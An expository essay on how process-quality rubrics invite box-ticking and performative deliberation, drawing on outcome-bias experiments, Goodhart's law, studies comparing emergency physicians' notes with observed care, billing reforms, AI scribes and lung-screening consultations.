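# Box-ticking and performative deliberation under process-quality rubrics

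## What a process rubric rewards and how box-ticking begins

A process rubric is a list of criteria for scoring how someone reached a decision or wrote it up, regardless of how the decision turned out. Typical criteria are that a memo lists alternatives, names the main risks and states how unsure its author is. Hospitals, intelligence agencies and courts use criteria like these. AI developers now use them too, when they train a language model by rewarding answers that a second model rates as meeting a written list.

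A person can satisfy most criteria in a process rubric without letting them influence the decision. Box-ticking means producing the evidence a criterion requires without doing the work that evidence is meant to show. It becomes performative deliberation when the evidence is text or conduct that looks like weighing options but had no influence on the decision. For example, a manager might settle on option A on Monday and add two paragraphs about B and C on Friday. The memo may score as well as one from a colleague who spent the week weighing all three.

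### Why score the process at all

Evaluators often can't wait to see whether a decision was right, so they need another way to judge it. A town that builds a wall against a once-in-a-century flood may not find out for decades whether the wall works, but someone has to decide this year whether to promote the engineer.

Luck is the next problem. If one adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, then after ten questions each, the weaker adviser will have done at least as well as the better one about 40% of the time. After a hundred questions each, this still happens about 9% of the time, and few people make a hundred comparable decisions under the same reviewer.

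Knowing the outcome also biases people who judge a decision. In the first of five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician decided to perform a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and -0.05 when he died. Each student saw both versions, well apart in the questionnaire, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, so the design probably understates the gap.

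The physician in a medical case might have known something extra, so another experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from -30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 when he won and -6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated the choice higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won.

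Believing that outcomes should not count did little to prevent the bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias. So did all four of the students who denied having taken outcomes into account. These are small groups of undergraduates, but FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful preregistered replication of the effect, by Aiyer and colleagues in 2023.

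Baron and Hershey thought a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision if the decision maker knew things that the judge cannot see, especially when the decision maker has a motive to mislead evaluators about what they knew. This is a problem for process scoring, because a person filling in a rubric usually has such a motive. Evaluators mostly use process scores when the writer has something to gain from them, which makes the scores less trustworthy.

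### Deliberation, and three ways to miss it

Deliberation, or weighing, means considering something in a way that could have changed the decision. A surgeon who seriously considers not operating, and then operates, has deliberated if some finding would have stopped the operation. An evaluator therefore cannot measure deliberation by counting changes of mind, because most good deliberation leaves the initial decision unchanged.

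An evaluator also can't tell from the text what might have happened under other facts, so the rubric has to rely on indirect signs. Many of its criteria are presence criteria, which a writer meets by including something, such as a list of risks. Others are absence criteria, which a writer meets by avoiding something, such as a false claim about costs. Presence criteria are easier to tick because adding a paragraph is usually enough, whereas an absence criterion requires the writer either to get something right or to say very little.

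Box-ticking comes in three forms, and they call for different evidence.

A **false record** is a record of a step that never took place. For example, a restroom cleaning sheet has a box for every hour, and at the end of an eight-hour shift the cleaner initials all eight, including three for hours spent elsewhere. A camera in the corridor would show that the cleaner didn't visit the restroom during those three hours.

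An **idle step** is one that took place but could not have changed the decision. For example, a manager who has promised a job to the deputy interviews two outsiders, politely and for the full hour, because company policy requires three interviews. Nothing the outsiders said could have won them the job. Checking the record against a video of the interviews would not reveal this, because the record is accurate.

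**After-the-fact reasons** are reasons someone comes up with to support a decision they have already made. Suppose a couple decides on a house at the first viewing, then lists its advantages for the parents who are lending them the deposit. Every advantage may be real, and the house may be a good buy. But the couple didn't choose the house because of the list, and if the roof had been worse, they would have written a different list for the same house.

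A single document can contain all three. None of them shows that the decision was bad, and the deputy may well have been the best candidate. But box-ticking spoils the evaluator's evidence, because the score can no longer stand in for results that nobody could check yet.

### One hundred memos

Rewarding a sign of deliberation weakens it as evidence, by an amount that depends on who produces the sign. Suppose an office writes 100 memos, and in 40 of them the author weighed alternatives. At first nobody gets credit for listing alternatives. Of the 40 authors who weighed them, 36 list them anyway, because they already have them. Of the 60 who did not, 12 include a list out of habit or for show. That makes 48 memos with a list, 36 of them by authors who weighed alternatives, so the chance that a memo with a list involved weighing is 75%.

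The office then starts scoring memos and gives a point for a list of alternatives. All 40 of the weighers now include one, as do 57 of the others.

| | Before lists earn credit | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lists among the 40 who weighed | 36 | 40 |
| Lists among the 60 who did not | 12 | 57 |
| Memos with a list | 48 | 97 |
| Chance that a memo with a list involved weighing | 75% | 41% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 1.05 |

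A reader who knew nothing about a memo would put the chance that its author weighed alternatives at 40%. Finding a list of alternatives in the memo now raises that chance by about one point. The office can report that the share of memos listing alternatives has about doubled, from 48% to 97%, although the number of authors who weigh them has not changed.

The general rule is a matter of odds. The odds that an author weighed alternatives, once the reader has seen a list, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

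P(list | weighed) ÷ P(list | did not weigh)

Before we see the sign, the odds that someone did the thing are 40 to 60. In the first period, 90% of people who did it produce the sign, compared with 20% of those who did not. The ratio is 4.5, which raises the odds to 3 to 1. In the second period, the rates are 100% and 95%, so the ratio is about 1.05 and the odds hardly change. The sign is evidence only to the extent that people who did the thing produce it more often than people who did not, so a reader can't learn anything from its overall frequency alone.

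After the change, only three memos lack a list, and none of their authors weighed anything, so failing the criterion has become a reliable bad sign. A rubric in this state can still catch very careless authors, but it cannot rank the others because passing has become close to meaningless.

The slide from 4.5 towards 1 is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, from 1975, was about statistical regularities, which tend to collapse once someone leans on them for control. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give the idea a simple mathematical form. What the evaluator sees, x, is

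x = η + mβγ

Here η is what a person would have done with nothing at stake, γ is their skill at gaming the measure, m is how easily anyone can inflate it, and β is how strongly the reward depends on it. When β is zero, x equals η, so the measure is accurate but has no effect on the reward. As β rises, people inflate the measure more, and because they differ in γ, a high x becomes weaker evidence about η.

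They advise relying on such data less than the data seem to deserve. In their illustration, an evaluator who keeps re-estimating and adjusting settles at a β of 0.7. A lower value, say 0.6, gives more accurate decisions because people pad less. But at 0.6 the new data will look good enough to justify about 0.75, so the evaluator has to commit in advance to not raising β.

Padding need not always make a sign uninformative. Frankel and Kartik also recall from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling that a sign can stay fully informative if it takes less effort to produce for people who have the quality than for people who lack it. Lists of alternatives used to meet this condition fairly well. Someone who had spent a week comparing suppliers could write the list in ten minutes, while someone who had not would first have to make up the suppliers' drawbacks.

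Language models have weakened that condition for many kinds of writing, including job proposals. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them with a short proposal that works as a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job on offer. Before language models spread, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers were right to value tailoring, because more tailored proposals tended to take more effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

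Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. The tool improved tailoring most for people whose letters had been least tailored, which is the jump from 12 lists to 57. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which, so people who tailored their own letters lost their advantage too. Employers then went back to judging results by giving more weight to reputation scores, which summarise a freelancer's past work, and that tends to favour established freelancers over newcomers.

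The harm from this is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of the market without the signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Cui and colleagues found no change in actual wages, hiring or completed jobs in the months after the launch, a result they call preliminary. A cover letter is a sign of ability and effort, while a list of alternatives is a sign of deliberation, but the two share a mechanism, and researchers have measured it for cover letters.

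### Ceremony and audit

Sociologists had described the same gap between appearance and substance decades earlier, without the mathematics. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many departments, rules and procedures that seem to bear little relation to their daily work. They argued that formal structure is often ceremonial. It shows outsiders that the organisation is a proper one, and outsiders reward that with money and trust whether or not the structure does anything. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if people smoke under it. A firm gains from having econometric analyses although "no one may read, understand, or believe them", because when a plan fails, managers can point to the analyses as proof that they acted prudently. The unread analysis is an idle step that still benefits the firm.

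Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations keep up ceremonial procedures by decoupling them from the work, which people get done informally while everyone avoids looking too closely at the difference. They expected this most where outputs are hard to appraise, as in schools, research units and government offices. Evaluators also turn to process rubrics in those places, for want of anything better, so box-ticking is most likely where it is hardest to spot. The article is theoretical and offers propositions for others to test. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, and even thought that the shared show of good faith might get the best out of people.

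Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, applied the argument to checking itself in *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999). The book starts from the spread of audits in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power argued that people expected more from audits than they could deliver, and that audits often did harm by imposing their own values on the organisations under inspection. Work has to be made auditable before it can pass an audit. According to a case study of Power's research in the REF, the exercise that grades research at British universities, firms needed risk systems that an auditor could check. Practitioners came to call the result "box-ticking", and risks that were easy to audit got more attention than complicated ones.

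Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three criticisms of the thesis: the book relied heavily on Britain, chose cases that already showed the effect, and offered no mechanism to explain why the effect persists. The second criticism also applies to accounts of box-ticking generally, because empty checklists make good stories and hardly anyone writes about the ones that worked. The likelihood ratio partly supplies a mechanism, since it shows how a good sign can lose its value as evidence without anyone intending to cheat.

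### What a visible process is still good for

Some steps help even when people do them mechanically. A traveller who runs down a packing list without much thought still finds out that the passport is in the other jacket, because reading the item is enough to prompt the check.

A written record also lets other people object. The manager who had already settled on option A still had to write something about option B, and if the memo gives B's cost as twice the true figure, a colleague can point out the error. The colleague might then weigh B even though the manager never did, and the decision could still change. Baron and Hershey's remedy for outcome bias also depends on records. They suggest reviewing a decision that turned out badly from the decision maker's position at the time, which is hard to do if nobody wrote down what the decision maker knew.

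Having to write a list may also make some people think. Frankel and Kartik's model deliberately leaves this out by treating padding as pure gaming that produces nothing of value. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea by making people answer for how they reason. In the memo example, suppose the new rule leads 20 of the 60 authors who had not weighed alternatives to start doing so. Now 60 authors weigh and list alternatives, and 37 of the remaining 40 list them for show. The office is much better than before, but the likelihood ratio is still only about 1.08, so a list is almost no evidence that the author of a particular memo weighed alternatives. The evaluator also counts 97 lists, the same number as if nobody's thinking had changed.

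## Emergency physicians' notes compared with what they did

Medical notes are one of the few records of a process that researchers have checked against the process itself. If a doctor writes that a patient's lungs sounded clear, an observer who was in the room knows whether the doctor listened to them with a stethoscope. In the United States, notes have also worked much like a process rubric, because the number of items a doctor wrote down helped set the price of the visit.

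### Two reasons to write a long note

American doctors bill each visit at a level, and higher levels pay more. Emergency visits run from level 1 to level 5, with a separate code for critical care. In 1995 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, tied payment to what the note contained. According to *Electronic Health Records* (2019), a commentary on emergency physicians' notes, the standards for emergency visits had seven elements, of which the history, the examination and the medical decision-making counted most.

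Doctors earned credit for the history and the examination largely by how much they documented. Part of the history is the review of systems, a series of questions about symptoms elsewhere in the body, such as rashes or blurred vision, which can cover up to 14 body systems. An article in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, explained that a physician had to document a minimum number of elements from the review and the examination to charge a given rate. The note was the only evidence a doctor needed to justify the charge. An insurer applying these presence criteria could count the systems in the note but could not see whether the doctor had asked about them.

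The other reason is fear of being sued. Defensive documentation means writing something in a note because it might help in a lawsuit, whether or not it helps anyone treat the patient. Defensive testing means ordering a scan or a blood test for the same reason. A defensive test at least happens, and a scan may show something nobody expected. If no result could have changed the treatment, the test is an expensive idle step. A defensive sentence takes only a few keystrokes, and it may be true, give a reason the doctor thought of afterwards, or describe something that never happened.

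It is hard to tell how much of a long note comes from fear of lawsuits and how much from billing, since the same padding serves both. Sermo's *Documentation errors*, a page from an online network for doctors, attributes much of the bloat to malpractice worries, but that is a company's opinion, not a measurement. In *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians*, Sharma, Kostis and colleagues (2008) found that more than half of the physicians they surveyed admitted to practices such as recording information they had not obtained themselves, or writing notes on patients they had not seen or examined. A survey can't show how many entries in an ordinary note are false records of this kind. Measuring that requires observing physicians as they work.

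### Following nine residents

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, compared physicians' notes with their observed behavior in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. They recruited twelve residents, who are licensed doctors still training in a specialty, and told them it was a time-and-motion study of how they took histories and examined patients. They did not tell the residents that their notes would be read, because knowing this might have led them to write more carefully.

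Observers followed each resident through ten patients at each hospital. Two audio recorders in the room captured the questions, and an observer marked each step of the physical examination on a checklist. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, chosen from 28 applicants, and all of them scored above 97% on a video test. Different researchers read the notes and processed the observations, and neither group saw the other's material.

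When a judgement was close, the researchers gave the residents the benefit of the doubt. If a symptom could belong to more than one body system, they sorted it in the way that raised the number of systems discussed and lowered the number documented. For the examination, they counted only entries that implied a visible act. They counted "Lungs clear to auscultation", which means the doctor listened with a stethoscope, but not "Respirations unlabored", which a doctor can judge from the doorway.

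After the researchers revealed the study's real purpose, three residents withdrew their data over privacy concerns. That left nine residents and 180 patient encounters, whose median length was under seven minutes.

| | Questions about symptoms | Physical examination |
|---|---|---|
| Body systems in the note (median) | 14 | 8 |
| Body systems confirmed by observation (median) | 5 | 5.5 |
| Share of documented systems confirmed | 38.5% (755 of 1,961) | 53.2% (760 of 1,429) |

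Much of the gap in the first column comes from residents writing that all other systems were negative, or words to that effect. They did this in 97 of 177 notes, and the researchers took it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When the researchers counted only the systems a resident had listed one by one, observation confirmed 54.2%, so nearly half of those had no support either.

Residents who used the shortcut had discussed a median of five systems with the patient, compared with four for those who listed the systems directly. An insurer that paid more for a note with 14 systems was therefore paying for about one extra system discussed. As with the likelihood ratio for the hundred memos, the longer list was almost no evidence of a more thorough interview.

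The false entries were spread unevenly. Berdahl and colleagues compared each patient's reason for coming in with the body parts the resident claimed to have examined, and counted the examinations nobody had seen.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination not observed | Heart and lung examination not observed | Abdominal or genitourinary examination not observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
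| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When a patient had a stomach ache, residents nearly always examined the abdomen. Their notes often recorded an ear, nose and throat examination too, but in 27 of 33 such cases the observers had not seen one. These entries look like false records of steps that mattered little to the decision, which is less worrying for patients than the headline figures. The residents seem to have considered the patient's complaint and then filled in the rest of the form, so the study is poor evidence of bad thinking.

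Some concerns remain. In 4 of 38 cases, a patient came in with chest pain or shortness of breath and the note recorded a heart or lung examination that the observers had not seen. The number is small and some of the four may be observers' misses, but a missing heart or lung examination is especially worrying in these patients. A doctor who reads the chart a month later also cannot tell which entries record something that was actually done.

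Most of the study's limits would make the notes look less accurate than they were. An undergraduate observer may miss a manoeuvre that a physician would notice, and a resident may have gone back to the bedside alone. The supervising physician also signed the note and could edit it, so some entries may describe an examination that the supervisor carried out while the observer was following the resident. However, people tend to be more thorough when they know someone is watching, which would make the notes look more accurate. All nine residents came from a single training programme, so I would not apply the 38.5% to American medicine at large, but the gap between 14 systems and 5 is too wide for missed observations to explain most of it.

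Berdahl and colleagues collected no billing data, so they can't show that money drove the padding. They chose two hospitals partly to see whether different billing pressures produced different notes, but each resident behaved much the same at both, which suggests the padding was a habit.

### Who fills in the boxes

Software explains part of the habit. Doctors usually type or dictate the story of the illness and their reasoning about it, whereas the review of systems and the examination are often ready-made text. A template inserts a normal examination, and the doctor is supposed to change or delete whatever doesn't apply. A doctor who didn't examine the ears would otherwise have to make up the findings and type them out, but the template has already filled them in. An honest note therefore takes more work than a false one, which is the reverse of Spence's condition for an informative sign.

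Berdahl and colleagues could not separate the effect of templates from everything else, so this explanation is plausible but unmeasured. Commentators who read a lot of charts share it. *If it wasn't done, don't chart it* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that its author has reviewed notes of 18 to 20 pages for patients with a fairly minor problem. Copying forward yesterday's note has a similar effect. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, warns that a quality investigator who sees copied examination findings could conclude that the team never examined the patient.

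Using scribes did not make the notes more reliable. At one of Berdahl's two hospitals, a human scribe assisted with nearly every note, and the other had no scribes. Observers confirmed 36.7% of the documented questioning with scribes and 40.1% without. For the documented examination, they confirmed 53.6% with scribes and 52.8% without. Because all the scribes worked at one hospital, other differences between the hospitals may have affected these figures.

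### Actors with hidden recorders

A resident with an observer at the bedside knows they are being observed. Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, avoided this by sending in actors. An "unannounced standardized patient" works like a mystery shopper, as Oxford University Press (2016) explains on its blog. The actor books in as a real patient and tells a scripted story that ought to prompt certain questions and tests. Because the script is fixed, researchers can compare doctors. Eight actors played four cases and secretly recorded their visits to 36 physicians in outpatient clinics. The researchers then compared 105 notes with the recordings.

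They found 636 errors, and 90% of the notes had at least one. Of these errors, 181 were recorded findings that had not taken place, an average of nearly two per note. The other 455 were omissions of things that came up in the visit.

Doctors left real work out of their notes more than twice as often as they recorded work they had not done. A missing item in these notes is therefore not a reliable bad sign, unlike a missing list in the hundred memos. A reviewer who marks a doctor down for a missing item will often be penalizing someone who did the work.

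Weiner and colleagues also worked out what each visit would have earned if the doctor had billed from the recording. In 21 cases the note supported a higher level than the recording did, and in 4 cases a lower one. The notes justified 40 visits at level 4 and the recordings only 23, an inflation of 74%. If the errors had come from carelessness, one would expect roughly as many in each direction. A payment rule that counts items would produce this lean towards higher bills, but the lean doesn't prove that any doctor meant to overcharge, because a template that fills in normal findings pushes every note towards a higher level whatever the doctor's motive.

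A smaller study shows how a note with this problem can still score well on a quality rubric. Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) video-recorded 49 visits, with consent, at primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. The same reviewers scored the notes from 1 to 5 on a standard instrument. Accuracy averaged 4.0, the second-lowest average, and the notes scored highest for being comprehensible and internally consistent, which a template can supply by itself.

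In these visits, when the clinician brought up a psychosocial matter, such as stress or trouble at home, 92% of notes reflected what was said, compared with 45% when the patient brought it up.

### When the reasoning became the paid item

Berdahl and colleagues thought further observation studies were unlikely because hospitals would resist them, and recommended that insurers stop paying for longer notes. In 2021, a reform already on the way shifted the emphasis of the billing rules for office visits from counted items to the doctor's decision-making and the total time spent. UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds* suggested extending the change to emergency departments, which happened on 1 January 2023.

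The 2023 rules dropped the mandatory elements of history, examination and review of systems. Doctors now include what they consider medically relevant, and the level of the visit depends on the decision-making section of the note. In *Teaching the New Ways*, Zapolsky, Cardell and colleagues (2024) list what the rules encourage doctors to write there, including the possible diagnoses, their own reading of test results, conversations with other clinicians, and their reasons for not ordering particular tests.

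Under the old rules, a sprained wrist might have been a level 1 or 2 visit. In *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*, Coleska, Meeker and colleagues (2025) explain that a minor injury like this may now qualify for level 3 if the note gives details such as why the doctor did not order imaging, or why the doctor considered a narcotic prescription and did not write one. Insurers now pay for evidence of deliberation, including options the doctor considered and rejected, where they used to pay for evidence of an examination.

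The change removes a reason to invent ear examinations, but it also replaces a claim that observers can check with one they can't. Someone in the room can see whether a doctor looked in a patient's ears. A doctor who considered an X-ray and decided against it, however, looks the same as one who never thought of it. If the second doctor writes "X-ray considered, not indicated" at the end of the shift, the note is false. If a doctor decided at a glance and worked out the justification while typing, the note gives a reason that came after the decision. Neither Berdahl's observers nor Weiner's actors would catch either problem.

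Still, I think the new rule is better. A sound reason for not scanning is useful to the next doctor even if the first doctor came up with it after deciding, while a record of an ear examination that never happened is not. As with the memos, writing the reason down may also prompt some real thought. Many doctors were already doing this thinking but couldn't bill for it.

Coleska and colleagues compared visits from January to March 2023 with visits in the same months of 2021 and 2022 at five emergency departments in one health system in the north-eastern United States. The share billed at level 4 rose by about 7 percentage points and the share at level 5 by about 1.5, while the share at level 3 fell by about 8. Critical care billing, whose rules had not changed, stayed the same, so sicker patients are unlikely to explain the rise.

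It is less clear what the doctors did differently. Coleska and colleagues had only monthly totals, so they can't distinguish a doctor who finally wrote down real reasoning from one who learned which sentences bring in payment. The departments had given staff lectures, videos, a tip sheet and "dot phrases", short codes that expand into ready-made text in the record. Some of the template text has presumably moved from the examination section of the notes to the reasoning section.

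Zapolsky and colleagues ran a training course of this kind for 54 emergency residents at a Brooklyn hospital in December 2022. Before each 30-minute session, the residents received an invented patient's history and examination and wrote the decision-making section as homework. Faculty marked it against a template drawn largely from the billing rules and sent back a model answer. During the sessions, the residents wrote another decision-making section in groups of four. Afterwards, the residents' level 5 charts increased and their level 3 charts decreased, and the shift was already significant among those who attended one session.

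The comparison has a serious flaw. The "before" months, October to December 2022, fell under the old rules, and the "after" months, January and February 2023, fell under the new ones, so the design can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the rule change. The exercise is reasonable teaching, since the residents had to think about the case on paper. But it also shows that a doctor can write a creditable decision-making section when nobody has made any decision about the patient.

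### Notes drafted by AI

An AI scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor reviews and signs. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

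A scribe like this might reduce false records. It works from what people said in the room, so there is no obvious reason for it to add a review of 14 systems when the doctor asked about five. A little evidence supports this. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study of 100 emergency clinicians, found that notes written with an AI scribe were about 690 characters shorter than notes without one, after adjusting for how sick the patients were, and that clinicians spent nearly a minute less per patient in the record. The shorter length suggests less padding, but the study did not compare the notes with what happened at the bedside.

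By contrast, billing rose among physicians who took up AI scribes. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco. They compared physicians who adopted a scribe with colleagues who did not, before and after adoption. Adopters billed 0.04 more relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price medical work) per visit and 1.81 more per week, partly because they saw 0.8 more patients a week. The weekly increase is worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. Insurers did not reject adopters' claims more often. Physicians chose whether to use the scribe, and Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the extra units reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing at a higher level than the care justifies).

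Other estimates are larger and come from parties with more at stake. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute study in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) reports that clinicians using an AI scribe at a Virginia health system recorded 14% more diagnoses of the kind that raise payments for Medicare patients in private plans, according to the scribe's maker. It also reports that diagnoses per visit at a Texas cancer practice rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

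Dai and colleagues think that many of the patients did have the fourth diagnosis, because busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions. The 455 omissions in the actor study support them, and show that a scribe has plenty of true material to add. But when Weiner and colleagues priced the visits in that study from the recordings, the number of level 4 visits fell from 40 to 23. If AI scribes only wrote down what a recorder hears, one would expect bills to fall, or at least not to rise. The comparison is loose, because the 2021 rules have since changed what counts towards a level, but it is a reason to ask what else the software is doing.

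What vendors sell may partly explain why notes differ from what doctors did. Dai and colleagues describe companies shifting from saving doctors time to improving revenue, and competing on how well their products arrange the transcript to support higher-complexity billing codes. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of clinicians' discussions, found that many valued the tools for capturing the language that payment rules require. When payment depends on documented reasoning and software writes that reasoning in the form that pays best, the note can contain after-the-fact reasons that the doctor approved but never had. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

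*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, by the data company Trilliant Health, gives a milder explanation. Outpatient visits at six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes shifted towards higher billing codes between 2018 and 2024, and the report attributes this mostly to better documentation under the rules. The period includes the 2021 reform, so the figures can't separate the effect of the rule change from that of the software.

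The clearest case of diagnosis codes increasing without a matching change in care comes from hospital admissions. Fortune (2026) reports an insurers' analysis of acute anaemia from blood loss in new mothers. At some hospitals, the share of maternity admissions with this code rose from 4% in 2022 to 12.3% in 2025, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, barely changed. An audit of the hospital system with the steepest rise found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. That system was not typical, and the analysis came from Blue Cross Blue Shield, whose member companies pay these bills. The American Hospital Association responds in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that investigators have documented upcoding by many of the large insurers.

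Some insurers have acted before the argument is settled. Dai and colleagues describe how, since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. This resembles Frankel and Kartik's advice to give an inflated measure less weight than it seems to deserve. But fuller documentation can keep a claim at the higher level, so the obvious response for doctors is to write more or buy a scribe that will.

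Dai and colleagues suggest a better check, in which auditors compare a random sample of signed notes with the audio. Auditors could then routinely make the comparison for which Weiner needed eight actors. But GAO points out that some tools do not store the recordings or transcripts.

### Whether a fuller note helps in court

Doctors who write defensively hope that a fuller note will protect them if a patient sues. No study seems to have tested whether it does, for example by comparing how similar malpractice claims ended for doctors with long notes and doctors with short ones. Such a study would be hard to do well, because doctors who write a lot may differ from others in the care they give, and patients whose cases go badly tend to have longer charts.

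A full and accurate note shows what the doctor knew at the time, which is the information Baron and Hershey wanted people judging a bad outcome to have. The argument for padding a note is much weaker. The Medical Economics commentary warns that charting an examination nobody did erodes the doctor's credibility with patients, other physicians and payers. A patient who remembers that no one looked in her ears, though the chart says someone did, can reasonably ask whether anyone listened to her heart. On Berdahl's figures, close to half of the documented examinations were ones the observers had not seen, and a lawyer could question any of them.

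Padding may have seemed safe because in most past lawsuits there was no observer. AI scribes could change that. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) reports that lawyers and auditors are starting to read AI-drafted notes closely, all of which carry a physician's signature. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) adds that the software's mistakes can be hard to detect and may lead to medical errors and lawsuits. A doctor who signs a draft without reading it has, at best, reviewed it in name only, and if someone kept the recording, the other side in a lawsuit can play it.

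## Lung-screening consultations and the surgical checklist

Doctors write the note after the visit, so a billing rule can lengthen the note without changing the visit. Some rules are meant to change the visit itself by requiring people to talk something through before they act. Medicare introduced one for lung-cancer screening in 2015, and from 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often surgical teams used a spoken checklist.

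### What Medicare asked for

A low-dose CT scan can find lung cancer early enough for surgeons to remove it. *Doctor discussions of lung screening lacking*, an article from the UNC Lineberger cancer centre, reports that in a large American trial, people at very high risk who had these scans died of lung cancer about 20% less often than those who had chest X-rays. But more than 95% of the nodules found by screening scans are not cancer. Some patients have unnecessary further scans and invasive procedures, and others are treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them, a problem known as overdiagnosis. A 70-year-old smoker with a weak heart could reasonably decline screening.

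When Medicare began to pay for lung-cancer screening scans in February 2015, it required patients to have a shared decision-making visit before their first scan, in which clinician and patient weigh the benefits and harms together. *Screening for Lung Cancer with Low Dose Computed Tomography (LDCT)*, a memo from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reprints the original wording. A physician, physician assistant or specialist nurse had to hold the visit and document it in the patient's record. The clinician had to establish the patient's age, lack of symptoms and exact smoking history. They had to use at least one decision aid, such as a leaflet or video setting out the options, and cover the benefits and harms of screening, follow-up tests, overdiagnosis, the false positive rate and total radiation exposure. They also had to counsel the patient on smoking, on returning every year, and on whether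 the patient was fit and willing to have treatment.

Most of these are presence criteria, and the rule did not ask for a record of what the patient feared or preferred.

CMS's *Lung Cancer Screening with Low Dose Computed Tomography (LDCT)* (February 2022), the version now in force, lowers the starting age from 55 to 50 and the smoking threshold from 30 pack-years to 20 (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year). It still requires the visit, a decision aid and counselling, but no longer lists the harms that the discussion must cover. Health educators and other staff may now lead that discussion. In its memo, CMS says it dropped the list to cut paperwork, and adds that decision aids had matured since 2015.

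Volk, Maki and Rogova (2026), in *The Counseling and Shared Decision-Making Visit for Lung Cancer Screening*, reviewed the 219 public comments that preceded the change. The largest group of commenters came from radiology or screening programmes. Some of the 91 comments about the visit asked the agency to abolish it, arguing that it kept people from getting screened and that other cancer tests had no such requirement. Volk and colleagues found that these objections lacked supporting evidence. Advocates of shared decisions worried that clinicians might read the new text as a lower standard, according to AJMC's *Recommendations to safeguard quality shared decision making for lung cancer screening* (2022). The list of harms was the part of the rule that an auditor could most easily have checked against a recording.

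### Fourteen recorded conversations

In 2018, Alison Brenner, Daniel Reuland and colleagues at the University of North Carolina published a study of what doctors said to patients about lung screening. They used a commercial database of recorded and transcribed visits, mostly to private practices. It held 5,385 visits to primary care doctors or lung specialists between April 2014 and March 2018 by patients of the right age for screening. A keyword search left 137, most of them about scans for other reasons. In 14, the doctor and patient discussed whether to start screening.

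Two of the researchers scored each transcript on the OPTION scale, which covers 12 things a clinician can do to involve a patient, such as listing the options or checking that the patient has understood. They scored each item from 0 (no attempt) through 2 (the minimum level of skill) to 4 (a high standard). On "explains the pros and cons", for instance, a doctor who talks about only one option scores 1. They then converted the total to a scale of 0 to 100.

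The average score was 6, and the highest was 17. For eight of the 12 behaviours, including explaining pros and cons, no conversation reached the minimum. Every doctor recommended the scan. None explained false positives adequately, none mentioned overdiagnosis, and there was no sign that any used a decision aid. On average, the doctors spent 59 seconds on screening in visits of about 13 minutes.

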